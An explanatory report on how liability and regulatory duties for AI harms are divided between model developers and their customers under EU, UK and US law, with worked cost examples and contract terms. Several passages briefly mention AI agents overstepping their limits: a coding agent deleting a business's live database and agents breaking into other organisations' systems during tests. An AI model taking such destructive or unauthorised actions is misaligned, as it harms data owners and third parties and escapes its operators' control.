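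The Omnibus also makes it easier for employers to look for bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had a special legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends that basis to deployers, under strict safeguards and only where synthetic or anonymised data would not do. An employer could use such data to compare the screener's results across ethnic groups. Karvonen and Marks found that such comparisons can reveal bias that does not appear in a model's written explanations. The new provision permits these checks but does not require them.

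The new ban covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It divides duties between provider and deployer unusually clearly. A provider may not market a system intended to make such images. It also may not market a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make such images. An advertising agency that makes ordinary pictures with a poorly protected image generator therefore does not break the ban, even if the generator accidentally produces a forbidden image.

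For this one harm, European law requires the provider to look for foreseeable misuse, as the Berkeley researchers had recommended for general-purpose systems. A customer that sells an image app under its own name is also a provider, so it shares this duty with the company that trained the model. The safeguards may include cleaned training data, trained refusals and output filters. Providers must allow for people who try to get around these safeguards, but apparently not for those who would need significant technical modification to do so. If so, the developer of an open-weight model would not have to answer for a stranger who retrains it.

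The Omnibus also settles who supervises whom. If one corporate group builds both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority over the system, with exceptions such as policing and finance. National authorities supervise an employer that builds a screener on someone else's model. If the screener's fault lies in the model, the national authority has to get help from the AI Office, which alone supervises general-purpose models.

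### Roles inside the developer's firm

Developers of models with systemic risk can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they meet their duties. The code is voluntary, and signing it does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act.

Commitment 8 of the code assigns responsibility for systemic risk only within the developer's own firm. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) explains how to interpret this commitment. Measure 8.1 requires the developer to define and allocate four responsibilities, which it might allocate as follows.

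| Responsibility | Task | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervise how the firm assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Risk support and monitoring | Help the risk owners and check their work | A chief risk officer |
| Risk assurance | Judge independently whether the arrangements are adequate | Internal or outside auditors |

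The developer must describe this allocation in the safety framework that the code requires. The other two measures require the developer to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy attitude to risk. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries to produce a detailed checklist.

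Such an allocation could matter in an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, where on-call staff received an alert weeks beforehand and let the evaluation continue. A firm that has named a risk owner knows who should decide whether to continue. But the scheme does not include the health company or the employer, so a developer could fully carry out Commitment 8 without agreeing on anything with its customers.

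### Compensation under European law

A regulator can fine a company under the AI Act, but an injured patient must seek compensation under other laws. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

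The directive treats software as a product, whether a customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, and an AI developer as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a health company built its symptom checker on an excluded model, a patient could still sue the health company but not the model's maker. A court may have to decide whether a large firm that gives away its model's weights is acting outside a commercial activity.

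Component makers are liable too. If a defective model made the symptom checker defective, the patient could sue the health company, the model's developer or both. Each is liable for the whole loss, so the patient doesn't need to work out how much of the harm each company caused. Whichever company pays can then try to recover a share from the other.

A component maker has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. In the case where a privacy filter removed a feverish baby's age, the model's developer could argue that the health company's design caused the defect. The parents could still recover everything from the health company, which would bear the cost of a mistake that arose from the combination of its components.

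The directive also makes it easier for the patient to prove a claim. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. Someone who cannot inspect a model with billions of weights may well need these presumptions.

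These rules cover only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. They do not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses on their own. A rejected applicant therefore gets no compensation under the directive, and neither does a business whose live database the coding agent deletes.

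The Commission had also proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. A rejected applicant might have benefited, because the proposal was not limited to physical injury and damaged property. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

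The subject is under discussion again because AI agents reached other organisations during developers' tests. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Uuk said that several members of the European Parliament see a gap in the law that leaves people and businesses without full protection when developers' experiments cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains that the AI Act is sufficient to address the risks of autonomous agents.

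Both could be right, because the Act is meant to prevent harm and liability law is meant to compensate for it. After its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Commission asked developers, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, for information about their safety practices. Those requests may expose weak safeguards, but they will not compensate a company that someone's AI agents have broken into. The new product rules would not either, because they protect only individuals and cover only products that have reached the market or entered service.

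### The United Kingdom's missing statute

English law gives the injured patient less help. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, concluded in a 2026 statement on AI and existing private law that strict product liability typically covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. A patient falsely reassured by a symptom-checking app would therefore usually have to prove negligence in England, but could rely on the new directive in Germany. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the British rules.

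The taskforce thinks English law can resolve most disputes about AI without a special statute. A business cannot escape responsibility for false information merely because a chatbot produced it, which matches the ruling against Air Canada. But developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the supply chain, as Legal IT Insider reports in *AI liability clarified?* Much would depend on which harms count as unforeseeable. OpenAI, for example, has published figures on how many people ask ChatGPT about their health, so it might struggle to argue that harm from wrong health advice was unforeseeable.

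Members of Parliament are less satisfied. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a House of Commons committee report published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. The ninth is inadequate liability and redress. Others include the lack of any power to halt a deployment and weak controls on how developers use models internally before release.

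The committee suggests that five approaches may be necessary together:

- specific laws and regulations for known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- digital rights that give people protections and remedies
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models to do harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

The second would place a general duty on developers, regardless of what their customers did. The third is closer to a liability rule, because it concerns what an affected person can obtain. The fourth targets whoever misuses the model. The committee argues that each approach has limitations on its own and asks the government to explain how old and new laws would work together. It also points out that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. A British duty to prevent harm might therefore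 be easiest to enforce against companies that operate in the country, many of which are customers of the developers.

In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), another parliamentary committee called in September for a law that would spread duties more widely, across the entire AI supply chain, with one regulator to enforce it. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wants people to know when AI plays a part in decisions about them and to have a means of redress.

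### American states: frontier developers or hiring decisions

Three American states have passed laws regulating companies that train the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, protects employees who report dangers, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

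All three resemble the European rules for models with systemic risk in that their duties depend on who built the model and how advanced it is. They can also cover harm that happens before any customer is involved. California, for instance, requires large developers to send it summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. But none of these laws was written for employers that use résumé screeners, and an unfair rejection is far too small to count as a catastrophe.

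Colorado instead based its duties on the kind of decision an AI system is used for. Its 2024 law would have required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, but the state repealed it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It applies from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

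Colorado's new law is much lighter than the old one, and moves the focus from having companies prevent unfair decisions towards helping people contest them. It covers automated technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about people. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties of transparency and record-keeping. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes a shift towards telling people about the technology, explaining bad outcomes, correcting errors and giving them meaningful human review.

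The change in liability may matter more to developers. The old law provided for joint and several liability, under which an injured person can collect the full damages from either company. The new law divides liability by comparative fault and limits the developer's share to uses it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

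Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the employer 70 per cent at fault and the developer 30 per cent. If the employer had gone bankrupt, she could collect only $30,000 from the developer under the new rule, rather than the full amount as under the old one. Since only the attorney general can enforce the Act, such a case would presumably arise under existing discrimination law. The court would also have to set the percentages, which the facts alone may not determine.

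Developers and deployers cannot shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). A large developer therefore cannot use its standard terms to make a small employer bear the cost of a discriminatory model. But the developer can still describe its product narrowly. If its marketing and contracts never mention hiring, it may be able to argue that it is not liable for the employer's decision to use the model for hiring.

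### The résumé screener under both laws

An employer might access a general-purpose model through an API, fine-tune it on ten years of its own hiring decisions, and use it to score applicants. These are the main obligations of the employer and the model's developer in each jurisdiction.

| | European Union | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| **Applies from** | 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027, unless the court case delays it |
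| **Employer's role** | Provider and deployer | Deployer, and possibly developer as well |
| **Before use** | Manage risks, check the data for bias, write documentation, arrange human oversight, inform applicants | Inform applicants |
| **After a rejection** | Explain the screener's role if the applicant asks | Explain the outcome, correct errors, offer human review |
| **Developer of the model** | Give the employer information about the model | Liable only if hiring was an intended, marketed or contracted use |
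| **Largest penalty for the employer** | Normally €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $20,000 per violation |

The European rules would require the employer to examine those ten years of decisions before training the model on them. If its managers used to reject people with career gaps, the employer should find that out first, because the model could learn to do the same. Oversight would also have to be effective, so having a recruiter read only the twenty highest-scoring applications would probably not satisfy the Act.

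In Colorado the employer could skip that examination and might first learn of a problem when an applicant questions an adverse decision. According to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*, she can obtain an explanation of the decision, request the data and inputs that the employer relied on, and have a person reconsider the decision. These rights are valuable, but they do little for applicants who don't use them because they assume they were simply not good enough.

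If the employer bought a finished screener instead, the vendor would have the provider's duties under European law, and the employer would have only the deployer's shorter list. In Colorado, the vendor would find it hard to deny that it had marketed its product for hiring. In both places, the company that trained the underlying model would be one step further from the employer.

Whether an employer buys its screener or builds it also affects who must look for a fault that many employers share, such as undervaluing foreign diplomas. A European vendor must monitor its screener after selling it, so it could discover the fault across all its clients. Employers that build their own screeners on the same model are separate providers, and each has a duty to monitor only its own system. Neither law clearly requires the model's developer to compare those systems.

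## Arguments for placing responsibility on developers, customers or both

Legislators have divided duties between developers and customers in several ways, partly because of compromises and missed deadlines. To judge which division would work best, economists usually compare what each party would have to spend to prevent a harm. Others start from who had control, or from whether an injured person will receive any compensation.

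### The least-cost avoider

The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the idea well known in 1970. A factory can fit a guard to a power saw for a few dollars, while thousands of buyers would each have to be careful for years, so it makes sense for the factory to answer for saws without guards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the economist Steven Shavell's version, which holds that liability should fall on whoever can reduce expected harm at the least cost, and that if several parties can reduce it, any party that escapes liability will tend to do too little.

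Who should be responsible can depend on the number of customers. In the earlier symptom checker example, 10,000 sessions caused 40 harms with no safeguards. There were 10 harms if only the developer trained the model to recognise emergencies, 8 if only the health company had a nurse review the answers, and 1 with both. Suppose each harm costs $1,000, the training costs $15,000 and the nurse costs $12,000. The table shows the combined cost of harm and safeguards for each health company, in thousands of dollars.

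| Who acts | One customer | 100 customers | 100 customers, cheaper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Developer only | 10 + 15 = 25 | 10 + 0.15 = 10.15 | 10 + 0.15 = 10.15 |
| Customer only | 8 + 12 = **20** | 8 + 12 = 20 | 8 + 5 = 13 |
| Both | 1 + 15 + 12 = 28 | 1 + 0.15 + 12 = 13.15 | 1 + 0.15 + 5 = **6.15** |

With one customer, the nurse's review alone is the best choice, because training the model as well would cost $15,000 and prevent only $7,000 more harm. If 100 health companies use the model, the developer still trains it only once, at $150 per customer. Training alone is then cheapest, because adding a nurse would cost $12,000 and prevent only $9,000 more harm. If better software cuts the cost of the nurse's review to $5,000, both the developer and the customers should act.

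In this last case, choosing a single least-cost avoider would mean choosing the developer, at a total cost of $10,150, even though adding the nurse lowers the total to $6,150.

The developer's advantage also depends on all 100 customers needing the same safeguard. Suppose only one of them runs a symptom checker, and the training makes the model so cautious that each of the other 99 loses $500 worth of useful answers. The training then costs $64,500 in total and prevents at most $30,000 of harm, so the health company should act alone.

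These figures are invented, and real figures for harm and cost are scarce, so the method is more useful for identifying what the answer depends on than for calculating it.

### How liability rules change behaviour

A court rarely knows enough to tell each company which safeguards to buy, but it can make companies pay for harm and let them choose their own safeguards. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Economists often define that failure as omitting a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

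The next table applies several rules to the case with 100 customers and the cheaper review. It assumes that every injured patient sues successfully, that each company knows all the figures, and that the companies make no deals with each other.

| Rule | Who acts | Total cost per customer, in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | Nobody | 40 |
| Only the customer is strictly liable | Customer | 13 |
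| Only the developer is strictly liable | Developer | 10.15 |
| Both are strictly liable and split the bill equally | Developer | 10.15 |
| Each is liable for its own negligence | Both | 6.15 |
| Developer is strictly liable, but a negligent customer pays for the harm it could have prevented | Both | 6.15 |

Patients lose a safeguard that is worth its price if only the developer or only the health company is liable. The health company saves nothing by paying for a nurse when the developer bears all the liability, and the developer has no direct reason to improve the model when the health company bears it.

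Splitting the cost of harm equally between the developer and the health company would give the health company too little financial reason to hire a nurse. Once the developer has trained the model, a nurse would cost $5,000 and prevent $9,000 of harm, but the health company would save only its half, $4,500. Hiring the nurse would save it money only if it bore more than five-ninths of the cost of harm. Joint and several liability has the same weakness if the companies then share the cost equally. A court can avoid the problem by making the health company pay the full $9,000 if it had no nurse.

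A negligence rule leads both companies to add their safeguards, because each would otherwise have to pay for the harm its safeguard would have prevented. Even with both safeguards, one patient is harmed per 10,000 sessions and receives no compensation, because neither company was careless. The rule in the table's last row would compensate that patient.

The table presents negligence favourably because it assumes that a court can recognise reasonable care. Judges normally do this by imagining what they would have done in the defendant's place, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that they cannot do this for an AI system. It suggests asking whether the system did at least as well as a person would have. For the symptom checker, a court could hear evidence from nurses who give advice by telephone. The test works less well for the résumé screener, because the same errors may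 recur at many employers even if it errs no more often than a recruiter.

Strict liability removes the need for this inquiry, but it has little effect on a company that cannot pay the damages. A clinic with $200,000 in assets has much the same reason to be careful whether a patient might claim $1 million or $10 million. The same problem arises for a large developer if a disaster would cost more than the company is worth.

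### What the contracts say

Companies can improve on a bad liability rule by making deals with each other. If only the health companies were liable, the developer's training would still save each of them $7,000. None would pay $15,000 for it alone, but the developer could train the model and charge all 100 a little more. This works only if customers can tell that the model has become safer, which is difficult when they depend on the developer's documentation.

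Contracts can also undo a liability rule's effect on safety investment. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a market in which one provider supplies a model to several firms. Making the provider liable raises safety investment directly but lowers it indirectly, and the type of safety cost determines which effect is larger. In one case, the provider passes its liability on through higher access fees, and neither investment nor profits change. Even then, the rule may help an injured patient by letting them sue a company with more money.

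Companies' published terms mostly protect the seller. Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the terms of six generative AI services from the viewpoint of a consumer in the European Union. All six disclaimed any assurance about the quality, availability or appropriateness of the service, even to paying users. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that some terms for coding tools contain an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses.

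| Company | Term |
|---|---|
| Replit | Users cover any loss Replit suffers because of their use |
| Cursor | Users cover claims over unauthorised use, broken laws or content they submit |
| JetBrains | Users cover claims about their inputs and outputs |
| Anthropic | Its total liability is at most the amount the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI | It covers some claims about outputs for business customers, unless they disabled, ignored or did not use relevant safety features |

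If an agent on Replit deletes a user's live database and someone whose records were in it sues Replit, Replit could try under its terms to recover the cost from the user, who probably had the least chance of preventing the deletion. Under Anthropic's liability cap, a customer that had paid $240 and lost data worth $50,000 could recover at most $240 from Anthropic.

OpenAI's term creates better incentives, because customers keep their protection by leaving the safeguards on. But it could also encourage them to treat the safeguards as sufficient and skip their own tests.

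A usage policy, the developer's list of forbidden uses, can shift responsibility to customers even if it has no terms about who pays for harm. If the policy bans using the model for hiring decisions and an employer uses it to rank applicants anyway, the developer can call the result misuse. That is fair if the developer enforces the ban, but much less fair if the developer knows from its records that thousands of employers ignore it.

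Companies may ask for more in their published terms than a court will enforce. Consumer law can invalidate unfair terms, and large customers can negotiate. An agreement between the developer and the customer doesn't bind someone who never signed it, such as a rejected applicant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that contracts can divide a loss between provider and deployer but cannot assign it to the person harmed.

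Regulators can give customers more bargaining power. Britain's financial regulator requires firms that outsource work to make sure their suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator, and allow access to data and premises. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, this has led suppliers to offer special terms for financial firms. The paper argues that AI providers are likely to resist making similar promises about agents, because an agent's unwanted actions are hard to predict.

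### Making developers pay

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the US Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate". The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but there are few precedents on who must pay when an AI agent causes harm, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

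*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who thinks AI agents could do things that would be crimes for a human, and "no one could be liable under current law". For instance, the main American hacking law requires proof of intent. If an agent breaks into a company's computers to finish a task, a prosecutor may find no person who intended the break-in. Weil's warning fits Rossini's finding that developers' liability has essential gaps.

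Porcaro would apply the old law on ultrahazardous activities to advanced AI. Under that law, a firm that blasts rock with dynamite is liable for flying debris however careful it was, because some danger remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. He considers advanced AI similar, since developers describe models with growing hacking skills and imperfect guardrails. Strict liability would give companies a reason to invent better safeguards, and judges and juries would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a new science.

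Porcaro's version might make the hosting provider and the user of the model jointly and severally liable, so the whole burden would not necessarily fall on developers. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was the developer, hosting provider and user. When an open-weight model runs on rented machines, however, the hosting provider could be a cloud company that knows nothing about the task, and the developer might not be liable.

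He also concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for activities that threaten injury or property damage. Courts would have to extend it to cover stolen data and lost money, and extend it further to cover an unfair rejection by a résumé screener. The theory is therefore more useful for agents that can seriously damage other people's systems than for everyday decisions about people.

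American proposals differ in how much a careful developer would have to pay:

- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, according to Stanciuc, which resembles negligence.
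- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI. A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for suing a developer.
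- The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes strict liability for developers of the most powerful systems, but only if those systems cause catastrophic harm.

The institute mainly argues that victims cannot prove a developer was careless when the developer holds the evidence about design, training and safety choices. It adds that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller firms that can barely test or repair the model. The published terms for coding tools give this second argument some support, although they do not show how often developers rely on such terms.

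Strict liability for developers makes less sense when the customer knew about the danger. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, developers are best placed to find and correct defects because AI is so opaque to everyone else, but they should not be solely accountable when a doctor knowingly relies on a tool with a known error rate. Holding such a doctor liable can work well, because the doctor knows about the danger and can easily change course. A patient who trusts a symptom checker usually knows much less about the danger.

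Under the AI LEAD Act, customers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without authority, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). They could ask a court to dismiss the case against them if the developer is available and solvent. That protects small customers and leaves the injured person with someone who can pay. It could also remove a careless customer's reason to improve, depending on how readily courts grant these requests.

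A different objection is that damages come too late. Ramakrishnan (2026) considers liability after the event, on its own, "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". Developers do much of the work of discovering what their models can do, and he wants government bodies or neutral experts to check beforehand that they are doing it properly. His objection is strongest for catastrophes, where there may be nobody left to compensate or no company rich enough to pay. In the case of a wrongly rejected job applicant, checking the model beforehand would find little, because the employer would not yet have written its instructions for the model.

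### Duty in proportion to knowledge and control

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* takes a middle position, dividing duties according to each party's knowledge, control, contribution to the risk and capacity to prevent harm. It would keep primary responsibility with the regulated firm that uses the AI, because that firm governs the service in which the AI acts.

The paper bases its argument on what information reaches the firm that deploys the model. Suppliers may keep a known risk confidential, or may not know that they have created it. Other risks appear only when parts from different suppliers operate together, as when a privacy filter and a search program turned sound fever guidance into dangerous advice. A bank can therefore break a rule because of a weakness it could neither see nor repair. The developer may know about the weakness but not that the bank is using the model to advise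 people in debt, so neither has both knowledge and control.

Sharing duties between the bank and the developer would make use of both the developer's information and the bank's knowledge of its clients. However, the four criteria can favour different parties, and the paper gives no weights for them. For example, the developer of a résumé screener that penalises career gaps trained the model and may be able to correct its activations, but the employer chose the use, controls the prompt and can compare rejection rates. Two reasonable regulators could therefore apply the criteria and divide responsibility differently.

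Microsoft, which sells AI to regulated firms, paid for the research, though the researchers take responsibility for the paper's views. The paper recommends leaving the customer primarily responsible, which would suit such a company, but it also recommends extending regulation to suppliers, which probably would not.

British finance already has one way of extending it. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. A designated supplier must assess itself every year, rehearse for incidents and submit to an annual review. According to the paper, the major AI developers are likely to become candidates. The paper also lists possible problems: foreign governments may object, regulators may lack the expertise to use what they learn, and a developer with customers in fifty countries could face contradictory rules.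 Finance is a fairly easy case, since its regulators already coordinate across borders.

### Building competence among customers

Some safety practitioners would focus more on preparing customers. They argue that every organisation that relies heavily on AI needs people who can test it, monitor it and switch it off, because many dangers don't exist until someone connects the model to real users and data. This approach has precedents in other industries. Airlines do not build aircraft but must run their own safety programmes. In 2011 American bank supervisors told banks to manage the risks of the financial models they used, including those they bought, and to have models challenged by informed people who had not built them.

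In the cost example, the customer's competence might cut the cost of the nurse's review from $12,000 to $5,000. Competence therefore affects who should act as well as how well the customer performs. Under a law that placed heavy duties on unprepared customers, the review would cost $12,000, but both safeguards could be obtained cheaply if the law first helped those customers learn.

Relying on customers' competence has limits. A firm with thirty staff cannot hire an evaluation team, though it can give one person the authority to turn off its résumé-screening software. A bank can afford specialists who are independent of the people who want to launch the product. Neither can retrain a model it reaches through a programming interface. Competence also does not stop a customer who wants to build a weapon, so even people who want customers to do most safety work tend to make the developer responsible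 for limiting capabilities that would help build one.

### A duty without the evidence

A company may be legally required to explain a decision that it cannot reconstruct. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Ana Jankov and Piernot describe how companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds that shaped a particular result. Suppose the screener rejects a woman in April, the vendor then replaces the model, and she challenges the decision in October. Testing the same résumé again may produce a different score. The employer can explain how the current system works, but not why the earlier one rejected her.

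This is a serious objection to putting the duty on customers, but they can partly answer it. The employer chose the prompt and the score needed for an interview, so it could have saved both with each decision. It needs the vendor or developer to tell it the model's version and announce changes. Even with better records, the employer could not learn why training led the model to give lower scores to applicants with career gaps, and the developer may not know either.

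Agents make the problem harder because they can pass work to other agents. Srinivasan (2026) notes that a customer may not know which agents acted on its behalf. Without a record of the instructions and data the agents exchanged at each step, an injured person can hardly show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing the fault. The best rules in the cost table then cannot be applied, because they all require someone to determine what a missing safeguard would have prevented.

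Lawmakers could require the records, as the European Union does for high-risk systems, or presume fault when a company cannot produce them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that a company that monitors its AI closely creates evidence against itself, while one that barely monitors it can plausibly claim ignorance. Presuming fault when logs are missing would reverse this incentive to monitor less. However, complete logs would also contain patients' symptoms and applicants' histories, so somebody would have to protect them and delete them in time.

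### When everyone's duty becomes nobody's

Shared duties can make each party careless. Suppose a developer and a health company each test the symptom checker for dangerous answers about chest pain, and each would catch a given fault 90 per cent of the time. If their tests are independent, both miss it only 1 per cent of the time. But if each tests less carefully because it is counting on the other, and catches the fault only 60 per cent of the time, both miss it 16 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a single careful tester.

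The Coalition for Secure AI would name one accountable party for each component, which prevents this kind of reliance but can leave the connections between components unwatched. Another approach keeps the overlap but makes it costly to rely on someone else. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would treat developers as manufacturers and allow joint and several liability across the AI value chain. A health company that skipped its tests could then be liable for a patient's entire claim, and so could the developer, which would give each a reason to ask what the other had tested.

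The bill's approach can be harsh on a rich company that was barely at fault, because the injured person will usually pursue whoever can pay. Colorado's new law avoids this by limiting each company to its own share. But if one company cannot pay, the injured person bears the loss, even though they could usually have done less than either company to prevent the harm.

The law can also give the parties separate tasks while keeping both answerable to the injured person. A contract might require the developer to test each update and the health company to test the finished service every month. The patient could sue either, and the contract would help a court decide who had failed and should reimburse the other. This suits companies that deal with each other directly, but is much less practical for an open-weight model, whose developer may never learn who its customers are.

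Holding a system's user responsible at least prevents everyone from blaming the machine. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the Dutch data protection regulator rejected that defence because an organisation that deploys a decision-making system and uses its output becomes responsible for it.
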